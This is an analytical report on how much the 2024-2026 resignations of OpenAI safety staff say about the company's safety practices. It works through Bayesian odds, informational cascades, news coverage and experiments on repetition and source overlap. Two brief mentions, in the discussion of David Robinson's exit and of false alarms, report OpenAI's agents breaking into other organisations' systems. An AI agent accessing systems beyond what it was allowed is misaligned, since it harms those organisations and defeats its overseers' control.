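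People can decide independently without providing independent evidence. Business Insider described Gretchen Krueger as echoing Leike's concerns. She had decided to leave before she heard that he was leaving, but she could still have made the same errors of judgement.

Resigning on the same day is weak evidence that people left for the same reason. When Mira Murati and two other leaders resigned on the same day in September 2024, Altman said they had decided "independently of each other and amicably", The Hill reported. He said it made sense to announce the changes together for a smooth handover. If so, the timing reflects how OpenAI managed the news rather than why the three left.

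Colleagues also influence one another directly. For *Turnover Contagion* (2009), Felps, Mitchell and others surveyed 8,663 employees of an American chain of clubs and resorts and 234 employees of a bank, then recorded who quit over the next year and a half to two years. They measured how embedded people were in their jobs: how well they fitted in, how many ties they had and how much they would lose by leaving.

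Employees with more embedded colleagues quit less often, even after the researchers allowed for each person's own embeddedness and job satisfaction. When colleagues' embeddedness was one standard deviation higher, the yearly chance of quitting fell from 15.4% to 8.5% at the clubs and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. Job hunting seemed to explain the link at the bank, where employees were more likely to quit if their colleagues were updating their CVs and going to interviews.

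Felps and colleagues did not observe what employees saw or heard their coworkers do. They also did not measure leadership quality, so a bad manager might have weakened everyone's attachment to the job at once. Exits would cluster whether employees influenced one another or shared a bad manager. At OpenAI, Rosie Campbell named her colleagues' departures as one reason for her own.

Exits can also cluster because people learn from them. Murto and Välimäki (2010), in *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game*, analysed a game in which players don't know whether staying is worthwhile. Each learns from private experience and from watching who leaves. Pessimists are more likely to leave, so a departure makes the remaining players more pessimistic, while a period without departures makes them more optimistic. For long stretches, this optimism offsets the players' private disappointments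 and few people leave. Then someone leaves, and several others may follow. The wave ends when a period passes with no exits, or when every player who still had doubts has left.

If OpenAI's researchers behaved like this, the exits in the spring of 2024 could have begun without any dramatic event. Kokotajlo had been thinking about leaving since before the boardroom crisis, and others may have had doubts for just as long. Those who follow others out in such a wave are also acting on disappointments of their own. But players in the game leave when staying no longer benefits them personally. A researcher may likewise leave because the work has become pointless, and such a departure is weaker evidence of danger to the public.

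An informational cascade is a purer form of imitation, in which people ignore what they know and copy those before them. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion slightly favours A, but 99 of the 100 have private tips that B is better. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B only cancels out the first person's tip, so the second person follows general opinion and also goes to A. The third learns nothing from the second's choice, so they are in the same position and go to A too, as does everyone after them.

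In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out how often such crowds go wrong. If each person's private information is right 70% of the time, their formulas give a 25% chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice, only slightly better than the 30% chance that one person acting alone would be wrong. Once a cascade has begun, later choices carry no information, so a tenth resignation that was part of a cascade would add nothing to the evidence from the first few.

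OpenAI's departures don't fit a pure cascade very well. By Kokotajlo's count, 16 of the 30 people working on AGI safety were still there in August 2024, whereas in a pure cascade everyone would have followed those who left. Bikhchandani and colleagues also assume that people can see what others do but not what those others know. If people can share their information, enough contrary evidence will eventually change what the crowd does. OpenAI staff could talk to colleagues before they left, and several published their reasons afterwards. Until May 2024, however, the company's exit agreements kept outsiders and former colleagues in roughly the position of Banerjee's diners, who could see other people's choices but not their reasons.

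A cascade can also keep people from leaving. If most researchers stayed because everyone else was staying, their decision to stay was weak evidence about OpenAI, and the first departures were more informative than later ones. Saunders resigned in February 2024, when he had few examples to copy.

### Why later exits may add more than they seem to

The nine people who resigned with a complaint came from more than one team and left at different times. Four left or gave notice by May 2024, four more left that autumn and winter, and David Robinson resigned in October 2026.

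If every pair of these exits had a correlation of 0.5, the nine would count as 1.8 independent exits and raise a belief from 20% to 64%. If the correlation were 0.5 within each group but only 0.2 between groups, they would count as 2.7 and raise the belief to 83%. Both results assume a likelihood ratio of 3 for each independent exit. That is generous for Brundage and Adler, who criticised the whole industry, but the comparison shows how much the spread over time could matter.

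In this calculation, Robinson's exit has about twice the weight of any other because he overlaps less with the rest. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result from earlier research on advice, where adding the most accurate expert available can help less than adding one who disagrees with the group more often. Robinson wrote the safety reports for product launches and objected to OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. One more researcher from Superalignment might have known more about alignment but would probably have repeated more of what Leike had already said.

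Robinson had also worked at OpenAI through the boardroom crisis and the departures of 2024. Someone who just follows colleagues would have left then, so contagion is a poor explanation for his resignation. He had also seen OpenAI's agents break into other companies' systems, which happened after the earlier leavers had gone. But his long stay had been mild evidence in OpenAI's favour, and part of the effect of his exit was to cancel that evidence.

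### Little news is not counter-evidence

By 2026, another safety researcher leaving OpenAI probably surprised few people who followed the company. An event that everyone expects changes beliefs very little. Suppose a critic and a defender of OpenAI both see a 90% chance of another exit within the year. When it happens, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither has a reason to change their mind.

Earlier exits still count as evidence even when the latest one adds none. If earlier departures had raised an outsider's estimate from 20% to 61%, an expected departure would leave it at 61%, because it multiplies the odds by 1. A reader may reasonably skip the story of the latest exit, but has no reason to go back to 20%.

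The total would fall only if later exits showed that people leave careful and neglectful companies at similar rates. Suppose 40% of safety researchers, rather than 20%, leave even a careful company each year. If 60% leave a neglectful one, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.5 for the old exits as well as the new. Five exits with a correlation of 0.5 would then support a belief of only 33%. If careful companies also lost 60% a year, the ratio would be 1, and the outsider's belief should return to its original 20%.

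Anyone who counts each protest resignation as evidence against OpenAI must also count the years without one as evidence in its favour. Nearly two years passed between Campbell's resignation and Robinson's, which was the next to include a criticism aimed mainly at OpenAI. Suppose a year without such a resignation has a 40% chance if the company neglects safety and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Each quiet year then halves the odds that the company neglects safety, and two would lower a 61% probability of neglect to 28%. The true effect was probably smaller, because the people most inclined to protest had already left in 2024, which made a quiet year more likely even at a neglectful company.

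### Exits from rival companies

People leave other AI companies too. How a safety resignation at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI should affect beliefs about OpenAI depends on the exact claim being assessed.

Suppose an outsider sees three possibilities: no leading AI company neglects safety, only OpenAI does, or they all do. Suppose also that a safety researcher is three times as likely to leave a company that neglects safety as one that doesn't.

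| Possibility | At the start | After an exit from OpenAI | After a further exit from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company neglects safety | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| OpenAI alone does | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| All of them do | 20% | 33% | 60% |

The rival's exit lowers the chance that OpenAI alone neglects safety from 33% to 20%, but raises the chance that OpenAI neglects safety at all, alone or with the others, from 67% to 80%. A defender who answers each OpenAI resignation by pointing to one at Anthropic has a good reply to the charge that OpenAI is unusually bad, but may be strengthening the case against the whole industry. Brundage and Adler made that wider case when they left OpenAI.

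Exits everywhere could also mean that safety researchers change jobs often because the work is exhausting and the offers are good. In that case the ratio of 3 is too high for every company. This explanation is hard to check because no leading AI company is known to be safe, so there is no safe company whose exits we could count for comparison. It helps somewhat to look at why people leave and where they go. Those who leave the industry and say that no company is acting responsibly are better evidence of a problem that all the companies share than those who move to a rival lab, which they presumably find at least tolerable, or well paid.

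### The people who stayed

A list of leavers omits everyone who could have left but stayed. Suppose a researcher has a 60% chance of leaving within a year if safety is neglected and a 20% chance otherwise. The chance of staying is then 40% with neglect and 80% without it, so each person who stays halves the odds of neglect. Starting from a 20% belief in neglect, five independent exits raise it to 98% if the people who stayed are ignored. If the team had ten people, counting the five who stayed brings the belief down to 65%. If it had 13, the eight who stayed slightly outweigh the five who left, and the belief ends up at 19%.

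Kokotajlo's count is valuable because it includes the people who stayed. On these assumptions, the 14 departures are much stronger evidence than the 16 decisions to stay, but how much stronger depends on treating all 30 decisions as independent.

Shared influences weaken the evidence from people staying, just as they weaken the evidence from people leaving. Colleagues who stay often have the same equity, the same managers and the same hope of improving things from within, which Brundage encouraged when he left. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of people staying counts as at most two independent decisions and can divide the odds by no more than four. Most of OpenAI's hundreds of other employees did not work on safety and had less chance to see whether the company neglected it, so their decisions to stay are even weaker evidence.

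People may also stay because others do. In the game that Murto and Välimäki analysed, players stay longer when they can watch one another, which helps those who are right to stay and hurts those who ought to leave. When conditions are bad, the group finds out too late. In 2023, a worried researcher at OpenAI could have been reassured by seeing that colleagues had stayed, while those colleagues were reassured in the same way.

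Current employees' statements are better evidence than their decision to stay. A count of who left and who stayed would have counted the four current employees who signed the "right to warn" letter as siding with OpenAI. It would have counted Tomek Korbak the same way until the company dismissed him.

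## How news coverage changed from 2024 to mid-2026

The dilution view predicts that reporters treated the first departures from OpenAI as a shock and the later ones as routine. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of articles that would settle the matter, which leaves only comparisons between hand-picked articles. Such a sample is skewed because searches for news about OpenAI departures mostly return articles that mention several of them, which makes words like "another" look more common than they were. An article's text also doesn't show whether it led the home page or how many people read it. And if editors grew so tired of the subject that they stopped commissioning stories, the sample wouldn't show it.

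### Fortune, May 2024 to January 2025

Fortune returned to the subject often enough to show how one outlet's treatment developed.

| Date | Words from the headline | What leads | Earlier exits | OpenAI's side | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2024 | "another of Sam Altman's chiefs" | The series | Two resignations and a dismissal | Asked, did not reply | 650 words |
| 17 May 2024 | "Top OpenAI researcher resigns" | Leike | Sutskever only | No request mentioned | 300 words |
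| 26 August 2024 | "Exodus at OpenAI" | The series | Ten names | Statement added a day later | 1,300 words |
| 24 October 2024 | "yet another AI safety expert" | Brundage, with a copyright dispute | A "string" that includes Murati | Quoted | 1,600 words |
| 28 January 2025 | "Another OpenAI researcher quits" | Adler | Under their own subheading | No request mentioned | 750 words |

Hetzner wrote the first of these on the morning after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. He called Leike "another" of Altman's chiefs and opened with a series of departures that might be hollowing out the safety team. Leike had not yet explained his resignation, and the closure of the Superalignment team had not yet been reported. Coverage was therefore describing the departures as a series when the story was a day old, so that language alone doesn't show that reporters had lost interest.

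Two days later Leike had made a quotable accusation, and Goldman and Kahn put it in their headline. The only other departure they mentioned was Sutskever's, so a reader new to OpenAI would not have learned that Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had also left.

Business reporters in 2026 covered safety departures as part of wider stories about OpenAI, but Fortune (2024) had already done so within ten days of Leike's resignation. By 23 May 2024, it was discussing the departures alongside a "laundry list of PR problems", including the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like her.

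In August the news was the number of exits rather than any single departure. Goldman wrote about Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left.

In his October article, Meyer examined Miles Brundage's reasons for leaving in detail. The headline looks more like fatigue, since it left out Brundage's name and paired him with a copyright dispute. Meyer also cited evidence unrelated to Brundage, such as a report that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. The earlier exits gave him a reason to look for a common cause.

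Nolan spent about two-thirds of her January article on Steven Adler and the race between AI labs. She put the earlier exits under a subheading about an "exodus of safety researchers" and repeated Kokotajlo's estimate from the previous August. Readers who had already seen the figure might easily have mistaken it for a second piece of evidence.

Fortune's articles did not get shorter as more safety staff left. Even without its copyright passages, Meyer's article is about three times as long as the report on Leike, who was better known and angrier. But Fortune published at least four articles touching on the May departures within nine days, including its investigation of the missing computing power. If Brundage and Adler got one article each, coverage per departure fell even though the articles were longer. Different reporters wrote the five articles, so some of the variation is probably due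 to personal style.

### From one company to the whole industry

Gizmodo started a running list of departed "AI safety advocates" in May 2024, which suggests its editors expected more names. It called the resignations of Sutskever and Leike the "latest in a series" and asked OpenAI who would lead Superalignment, but got no immediate answer. It also noted that many people at OpenAI still worked on safety.

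PC Gamer, a computer games magazine, would not normally cover a policy researcher's farewell message, but it covered Rosie Campbell's in late 2024 because others had left OpenAI before her. The magazine promised in its headline to explain why safety researchers "keep leaving", and first named Campbell in the third paragraph. In this case the earlier exits made a less prominent one newsworthy, the reverse of what the dilution view predicts. PC Gamer's owner, Future, announced a partnership with OpenAI the same day. The magazine disclosed this at the end of the article, which was plainly critical of OpenAI.

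By February 2026, news coverage was grouping departures from OpenAI with those from other companies. Under the headline "One exit after another", Tech Brew covered a week in which four people left three AI companies. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over advertising, and two co-founders left Elon Musk's xAI. Tech Brew presented the four as people responsible for keeping AI safe who were leaving over ethical concerns. Only Sharma clearly fits that description. Hitzig had an ethical objection but was not strictly safety staff, and the xAI co-founders left with friendly messages and no safety complaint.

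Manthorpe (2026) concluded in the Sky News article *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?* that the same departures "have little in common". Sharma had given vague reasons to do with values and wanted to write poetry. Manthorpe also noted that people often read a signal into a researcher's move even when the researcher leaves quietly.

Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge academic who studies AI, told Manthorpe that the wave was partly "illusory". He said that AI had become more important, so walkouts had become more newsworthy and the public saw more clusters of them. If 20 safety researchers left the leading companies every year, and reporters covered two of them in the first year and ten in the third, readers would see a fivefold increase although the number of departures had stayed the same.

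Shevlin's point is a problem for the accumulation view, because a growing list of names may reflect growing interest from editors. It is equally a problem for the dilution view, because it means a departure in 2026 was more likely to make the news than a similar one in 2024. But Shevlin also said worried employees might actually be leaving in greater numbers because of heated arguments about how AI should be used.

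### Four reports on one departure

When Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI became public in July 2026, reporters framed it in different ways. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* treated it as a personnel change, listing no earlier exits and noting that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired that year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) grouped his exit with those of other executives who were leaving.

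*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, linked his departure to those of other safety staff. Its search-engine summary called his exit "the latest in a long line of safety exits and team disbandments". Stan also wrote that the reorganisation "looks familiar", since OpenAI had put safety under a research leader before.

PYMNTS and The Next Web both used the word "latest", but they encouraged opposite conclusions. Listing Heidecke among departing executives tends to suggest ordinary turnover, while listing him among departing safety leaders makes readers wonder what is wrong with safety at OpenAI. The reporter's choice of list therefore matters more than the choice between "another" and "latest".

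Gizmodo was the most openly weary, writing that a head of safety at OpenAI "is pretty much always leaving". But its comparison with Spinal Tap's drummers works only if readers see a pattern, and the article also considered possible reasons for it. The generous explanation was that the industry is immature and the points where safety checks are needed keep moving. The less generous one was that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster, though Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of this. Its tone had also been joking in May 2024, when it summed up Sutskever's apology for removing Altman as "my bad, dude!"

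Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety and Heidecke made no public complaint, so the alarm over Leike's departure and the flat reports on Heidecke's don't show that the press had become numb. Lilian Weng, who held the same job before Heidecke and also left without complaint, in November 2024, is a much fairer comparison. Counting the articles that the same outlets published about each of them in the first week would come close to a direct test of the dilution view. The count would have to allow for the growth in AI news between the two dates.

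### Mistakes in the lists

Lists of departures helped readers see a pattern, but they often mixed different kinds of events. In May 2024 Gizmodo wrote that Leopold Aschenbrenner had quit, although OpenAI had dismissed him. Hetzner correctly reported the dismissal, but mentioned Aschenbrenner in the same sentence as people who had resigned.

Coverage also got dates wrong. Hetzner's article included a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote that Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had all left "over the last week or so". Saunders had been gone for three months and Kokotajlo for about one. The error makes separate decisions look like a mass walkout and the news seem more urgent than it was. Fortune later dated Leike's resignation to the Friday when he explained it, although he had announced it on the Tuesday.

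Gizmodo's timeline of July 2026 has eight entries, but only five are departures. Two others are team closures, and one is Joshua Achiam's change of title. Three of the eight entries concern Achiam (his team's closure, his new title and his resignation), so a reader who treated every entry as a separate warning would count him three times. The timeline also leaves out Weng, the only person who had previously left the job that Heidecke was leaving.

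Like some journalists, a writer at Lawfare, a website about law and national security, counted a doubtful case among the safety departures. In the spring of 2024 the writer argued that the departures of Leike, Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe should be "alarm bells". The writer reasoned that OpenAI had the best AI systems to study, as well as talent and money, so anyone who took the danger seriously would leave only if the company had abandoned safety work. The argument is strong for Leike and Kokotajlo, who said they had lost faith in the company. It is weaker for O'Keefe, who had taken a research post elsewhere. The writer also overlooked other reasons someone might leave, such as a quarrel with managers or a belief that they could do more good from outside.

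Some reporters were careful. Nolan, for example, listed Sutskever among those who had left but noted that he had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

### Two team closures

OpenAI's closure of Superalignment in May 2024 caused much more alarm than its closure of Mission Alignment in February 2026, at least in the coverage that is easy to find. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that a firm founded to protect the world from AI was looking more and more like "an impatient Silicon Valley startup". Tech Brew gave the 2026 closure one paragraph in its article about that week's exits. This may be because nobody expected better of OpenAI by 2026, but the closures also differed in almost every other respect.

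| | Superalignment, May 2024 | Mission Alignment, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff moved to other teams | About 25 | Seven |
| Purpose | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | Promoting the company's mission |
| Public promise of resources | A fifth of OpenAI's computing power | None reported |
| Leaders | Both left, and one accused the company | Stayed, with a new title |
| OpenAI's explanation | Closer integration with research | Routine reorganisation |
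| Other news at the time | GPT-4o, the exit agreements, Johansson's complaint | Resignations at three AI companies, Beiermeister's dismissal |

Reporters cited the earlier closure as a reason for concern. If low expectations explained the quiet response, they should have cited it as a reason not to be surprised. The AI news site Data Phoenix reported OpenAI's statement that the change was routine, but objected that this was the second time in recent years that the company had dissolved a team devoted to its mission. In *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, Panda (2026) wrote for Business Today that OpenAI had now disbanded a "core safety-focused unit" twice. Both left out the AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI had closed between the other two. However, editors who no longer expected anything of OpenAI may not have covered the latest closure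 at all.

Panda's description also made Mission Alignment sound more like Superalignment than it was. OpenAI had called Mission Alignment "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. Data Phoenix thought this understated the team's role, since it had also checked that the company's operations were consistent with that mission. Even so, closing the team did not end a research programme like Superalignment's.

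The competing news probably mattered less than it first seems. May 2024 was a crowded month too, but the other stories were also about OpenAI, and several supported Leike's complaint. News that the company had threatened former employees' equity gave readers a new reason to believe a critic. In February 2026, the closure competed for attention with much more dramatic statements, including Sharma's two-page letter and Hitzig's essay in the New York Times.

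The most important difference was probably that Achiam stayed at OpenAI. Leike had publicly accused the company and pointed to a broken promise that reporters could investigate. Achiam told Platformer, which broke the story, that he had a new job, and published a cheerful blog post about it. Panda's headline was as much about his appointment as about the end of his team.

The closure of AGI Readiness supports this explanation. OpenAI closed that team in October 2024, only five months after Superalignment, so expectations had had little time to fall. Yet the closure, which involved no public quarrel, drew limited comment. Brundage left on good terms, and Meyer gave the closure one paragraph in a long article about him. Showing that falling expectations had their own effect would take a case where OpenAI closed another large research team, its leader resigned with an accusation, and the press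 paid little attention. No such case occurred between Superalignment's closure and July 2026.

### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs offered a well-known account of how the public loses interest in a problem. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that attention often rises and falls in five stages, even when the problem itself barely changes:

1. Experts are worried, but the public takes little notice.
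2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or feel threatened by the problem, and often another issue takes its place.
5. The problem receives only occasional bursts of attention, though more on average than before its discovery.

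The coverage of OpenAI can be made to fit this sequence. Safety researchers were worried long before 2024, and the resignations of May 2024 were the dramatic event. By August, Goldman was reporting a fierce debate over a California AI safety bill, whose critics said such laws would stifle innovation. Adler's argument in January 2025 that a careful lab would fall behind its rivals was also about the downside of a solution. Coverage was then quieter for a year, until the burst of articles in February 2026.

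But a simpler explanation for the quiet year is that reporters had fewer resignations to write about, because few safety staff left OpenAI with a public complaint between Adler's announcement and Hitzig's essay. Downs's fourth stage requires interest to fall while the problem continues as before, so a drop in coverage caused by a shortage of events doesn't qualify.

The subject also lacks one of the three features that Downs thought made a problem likely to go through the cycle. Those features are that most people do not suffer from the problem, that the arrangements behind it benefit many people or a powerful few, and that it is not exciting enough to hold an audience. The first two apply to OpenAI's departures, since few people had suffered from the dangers that Superalignment studied and a great many liked using ChatGPT. The third does not, because the departures were dramatic. They followed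 a failed boardroom coup, after which "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke among people who follow AI, and employees who left afterward wrote open letters and newspaper essays.

Downs also assumed that the problem stays much the same while attention to it changes, but AI was changing quickly. Manthorpe suggested that the February resignations attracted so much notice because people feared AI's rapid progress, especially in software development. If so, the burst of coverage was a response to a growing problem rather than an occasional revival of interest in an old one. Downs's cycle fits either explanation, because a new burst of attention can count as the fifth stage or as the second stage of another cycle.

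## Experiments on repeated warnings and multiple sources

In an experiment, researchers can keep a piece of news the same and change only how often people hear it or how many sources it comes from. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment about resignations or whistleblowers at an AI company. The closest studies concern university exams, corporate scandals, icy roads and guesses about numbers. In most of them, people believed a claim more after hearing it more often or from more sources. But people also cared slightly less about misconduct they had already read about, and followed warnings less after false alarms.

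### Several speakers with several arguments

In 1981 the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty had students listen to arguments for a new compulsory exam, varying the number of speakers and the number of arguments. Three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded students more than one speaker who gave all three, and more than three speakers who all gave the same one. Harkins and Petty proposed that people start thinking afresh when a new person makes a new point. If so, extra speakers should make weak arguments less persuasive, because listeners will notice the flaws, and the researchers found that they did.

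In a 1987 follow-up, Harkins and Petty told some students that the three speakers belonged to a committee, and for those students the advantage of having three speakers disappeared. Students apparently gave later speakers extra thought only when they expected each to have an independent view.

OpenAI's critics meet these conditions fairly well. Jan Leike complained about priorities and computing power, Steven Adler about the race between companies, and David Robinson about trial and error. They did different jobs and left at different times. Anyone who read all three statements was in much the same position as the students who heard three arguments from three speakers.

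Most people probably read about the departures in news articles, though, and many of those articles listed names without giving each person's reasons. Ten names that all support the one point that safety staff keep leaving are more like three speakers with one argument. Adding weak cases to the list may even backfire. A reader who learns that Cullen O'Keefe took another job, or that John Schulman denied any lack of support for alignment research, may find the stronger cases less convincing. Readers may also have thought of the Superalignment researchers as something like a committee, since they shared a team and its leaders, but it would be harder to think of Robinson that way because he worked on product launches.

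### Hearing the same news again

People tend to find a claim more believable if they have encountered it before, even when it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements feel true. Roggeveen and Johar tested this against another explanation, that people assume a claim they keep hearing comes from several sources.

Repetition can matter more than the number of people repeating a claim. In *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues gave people misleading eyewitness reports. Repeated claims misled participants more, whether they came from one witness or several. This is compatible with Harkins and Petty's result, because extra speakers in their study increased persuasion only when they brought new arguments.

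Too much repetition can also put people off. In a 1979 experiment by John Cacioppo and Petty, students heard the same recorded message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose at first, as the students took in the arguments and thought of fewer objections, then fell as they began to think of new ones. Hearing a recording five times in one sitting is far more tedious than reading about five resignations over two years, so we can infer little from the fall in agreement about when readers would tire of OpenAI's departures.

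Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, used a more realistic setting. For 15 days they texted 607 American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing. One headline reported that a flight attendant had slapped a crying baby. By the final survey, participants had seen some false headlines 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and were seeing others for the first time. They rated from 0 to 100 how true each headline seemed and how unethical the behaviour was.

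Participants rated repeated headlines almost four points truer than new ones, but rated the wrongdoing in them about 1.4 points less unethical. In the researchers' statistical model, reduced anger accounted for about two-thirds of the softer moral judgement. Participants also found the repeated misdeeds less unusual, which accounted for a smaller share.

Both effects were logarithmic, with each doubling of the number of views raising the truth rating by about one point and lowering the unethicality rating by about half a point. If readers responded to departures in the same way, going from one departure to two would change their opinions as much as going from eight to 16.

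These results fit both the accumulation view and the dilution view, since people can become more convinced that a company is behaving badly while getting less angry about it. But the effects were small, and participants still rated the repeated misdeeds 79 out of 100 for how unethical they seemed. Participants also read the same sentence about the same unnamed company repeatedly, whereas each resignation from OpenAI was a new event.

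### Repeated news from different sources

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 participants judged a misdeed less severely after repeatedly reading an identical description of it. *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) describes five experiments, with 3,939 participants, that tested what happens when each report comes from a different source.

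In the experiments, repeated reports of a misdeed dulled people's emotions, which made them condemn it less. But reports from several sources also suggested that the misdeed was notorious, which made people condemn it more. Overall, repetition reduced condemnation in three of the experiments. In another, the researchers told participants that each repeated story had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled their emotions, but it no longer reduced their condemnation.

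The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* gives the size of the effect in two of these experiments. When 1,003 British participants read headlines from different news outlets, they rated familiar misdeeds 1.9 points less unethical than new ones on a 100-point scale. The difference was 3.1 points for 807 participants who saw the same headlines shared by different social media users, and also 3.1 points in comparable experiments by Effron that gave no source. Coverage by several news outlets may therefore be a better sign that a misdeed is notorious than posts by several ordinary users, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

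This evidence suggests that readers who see a public outcry after a resignation would stay more indignant than readers who see a headline that treats it as routine. Leike made his accusation during the scandal over exit agreements. Johannes Heidecke's exit instead prompted a joke about drummers, which signals that the event is familiar but not that it is notorious.

Participants in these experiments judged how wrong a known act was, not whether a company was dangerous. People reading about the OpenAI departures had to infer from the resignations whether anything was wrong. More resignations could strengthen the inference that something was wrong, even if each one caused less anger.

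### Warnings that come to nothing

Experiments on false alarms are more relevant to the fear that safety staff will sound like the boy who cried wolf. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They were given a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, and faced a large penalty if they didn't salt the roads and the roads froze. The experiment varied how often the computer advised salting on nights that turned out to be too warm for ice.

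InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a significant, moderate cry-wolf effect among the experiment's 354 participants. Those who had experienced more false alarms were less likely to follow the advice. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

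Participants in the weather study learned the outcome of every warning, but the departing staff's warnings had no date by which they could be judged. Someone who saw no catastrophe by May 2025 might therefore have been too quick to count the warnings of May 2024 as false alarms. Robinson described failures that would grow as systems became more capable, which a year without a catastrophe doesn't disprove. Leike was also complaining about what OpenAI was already doing, and within days Kahn's reporting supported his complaint about computing power. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so a fair count would include some dangers that had materialised.

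People may unfairly count the absence of a disaster as a failed prediction, even when nobody predicted one for that year. The weather experiment doesn't show whether they do, because it had no warnings whose outcome remained unknown. But its result on probabilities suggests a way to keep warnings credible for longer. If a researcher says there is a 5% chance of a serious accident within three years, everyone should expect a quiet first year. A warning that the company is heading for disaster, with no probability or time frame, will sound less credible with each month that passes.

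### Scandal fatigue

Political scandals provide a test of fatigue outside the laboratory and over decades. In *Scandal Fatigue*, a 2009 working paper, Kumlin and Esaiasson combined Eurobarometer surveys with data on elections in 19 Western European countries between 1977 and 2007. Few elections in the late 1970s involved a major scandal, but by the end of the period 40–50% did. Elections with a major scandal at first left voters less satisfied with democracy, but this effect faded as scandals became more common.

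This supports the dilution view less strongly than it first appears to. The published version, *Scandal Fatigue?* (2011), attributed most of the change to the scandals themselves and not to voters becoming harder to shock. It also reported that scandals involving several politicians and parties still reduced satisfaction but had not become much more common. Most of the increase in scandals therefore came from those that had less effect in the first place.

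The surveys are not an experiment, so other changes over those 30 years could explain part of the result. Satisfaction with democracy is also a much broader attitude than concern about one company. Still, the study shows how a public can look numb when it is reacting sensibly to weaker cases. The same could be true of reactions to the OpenAI departures. Most of those who left between early 2025 and the autumn of 2026 made no public complaint, so a muted response to them doesn't prove that people would have ignored another accusation like Leike's.

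### Sources that share a source

Repeated reports can also persuade people more than they should. Several experiments have tested whether people give less weight to reports that rely on the same information.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, used a guessing game to study the problem. Participants estimated how many items an imaginary container held, and earned more for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw computer A's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with a different computer's. Everyone knew how the reports worked, so both groups had enough information to reach the same answer.

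An example in Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper shows how the mistake arises. The computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Participants in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original numbers by doubling each report and subtracting 12, but anyone who simply averaged the four figures would answer about 9.9, because A's high estimate was in all of them. (The true number was 10, so in this round the mistake happened to help.)

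In the study's appendix, Enke and Zimmermann score each participant from 0, for fully correcting the overlap, to 1, for taking the reports at face value. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates. In the example, a score of 0.68 would mean answering about 9.2. Tripling the rewards barely changed the result, and people did not improve over ten rounds. But in a simpler version of the game, the median score fell to zero. Most participants could do the arithmetic but did not notice that they needed to when the problem was more complicated.

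News coverage of OpenAI is far more complicated than four numbers, so readers are even more likely to count a repeated figure twice, such as Kokotajlo's estimate of how many safety staff had left. The same mistake can help OpenAI if readers treat one company statement printed by 20 outlets as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested the problem with articles instead of numbers. Each of their five experiments had 240 participants, in three groups of 80. One group read one article for a claim and one against it. The other two read four articles for the claim and one against. The four favourable articles each cited a different expert or witness in one of these groups, and all cited the same one in the other. The table shows how much more confident these two groups became, on a 100-point scale, than the group that read only two articles.

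| Claim and setting | Four separate sources | One shared source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will improve, in news articles | +15 | +13 | 2 |
| Sweden should adopt a tax policy, in student essays | +12 | +11 | 1 |
| Japan's economy, with participants naming the sources before they answered | +14 | +11 | 3 |
| Japan's economy, among people who had said that separate sources were more believable | +20 | +14 | 6 |
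| A bear was on a school campus | +23 | +4 | 19 |

In the first four rows, the difference between separate and shared sources was not statistically significant. Participants could usually recognise which sources the articles had cited, so poor memory does not explain the result. Half of the participants in the fourth experiment had just said that separate sources were more believable, but they showed no clear sign of acting on this.

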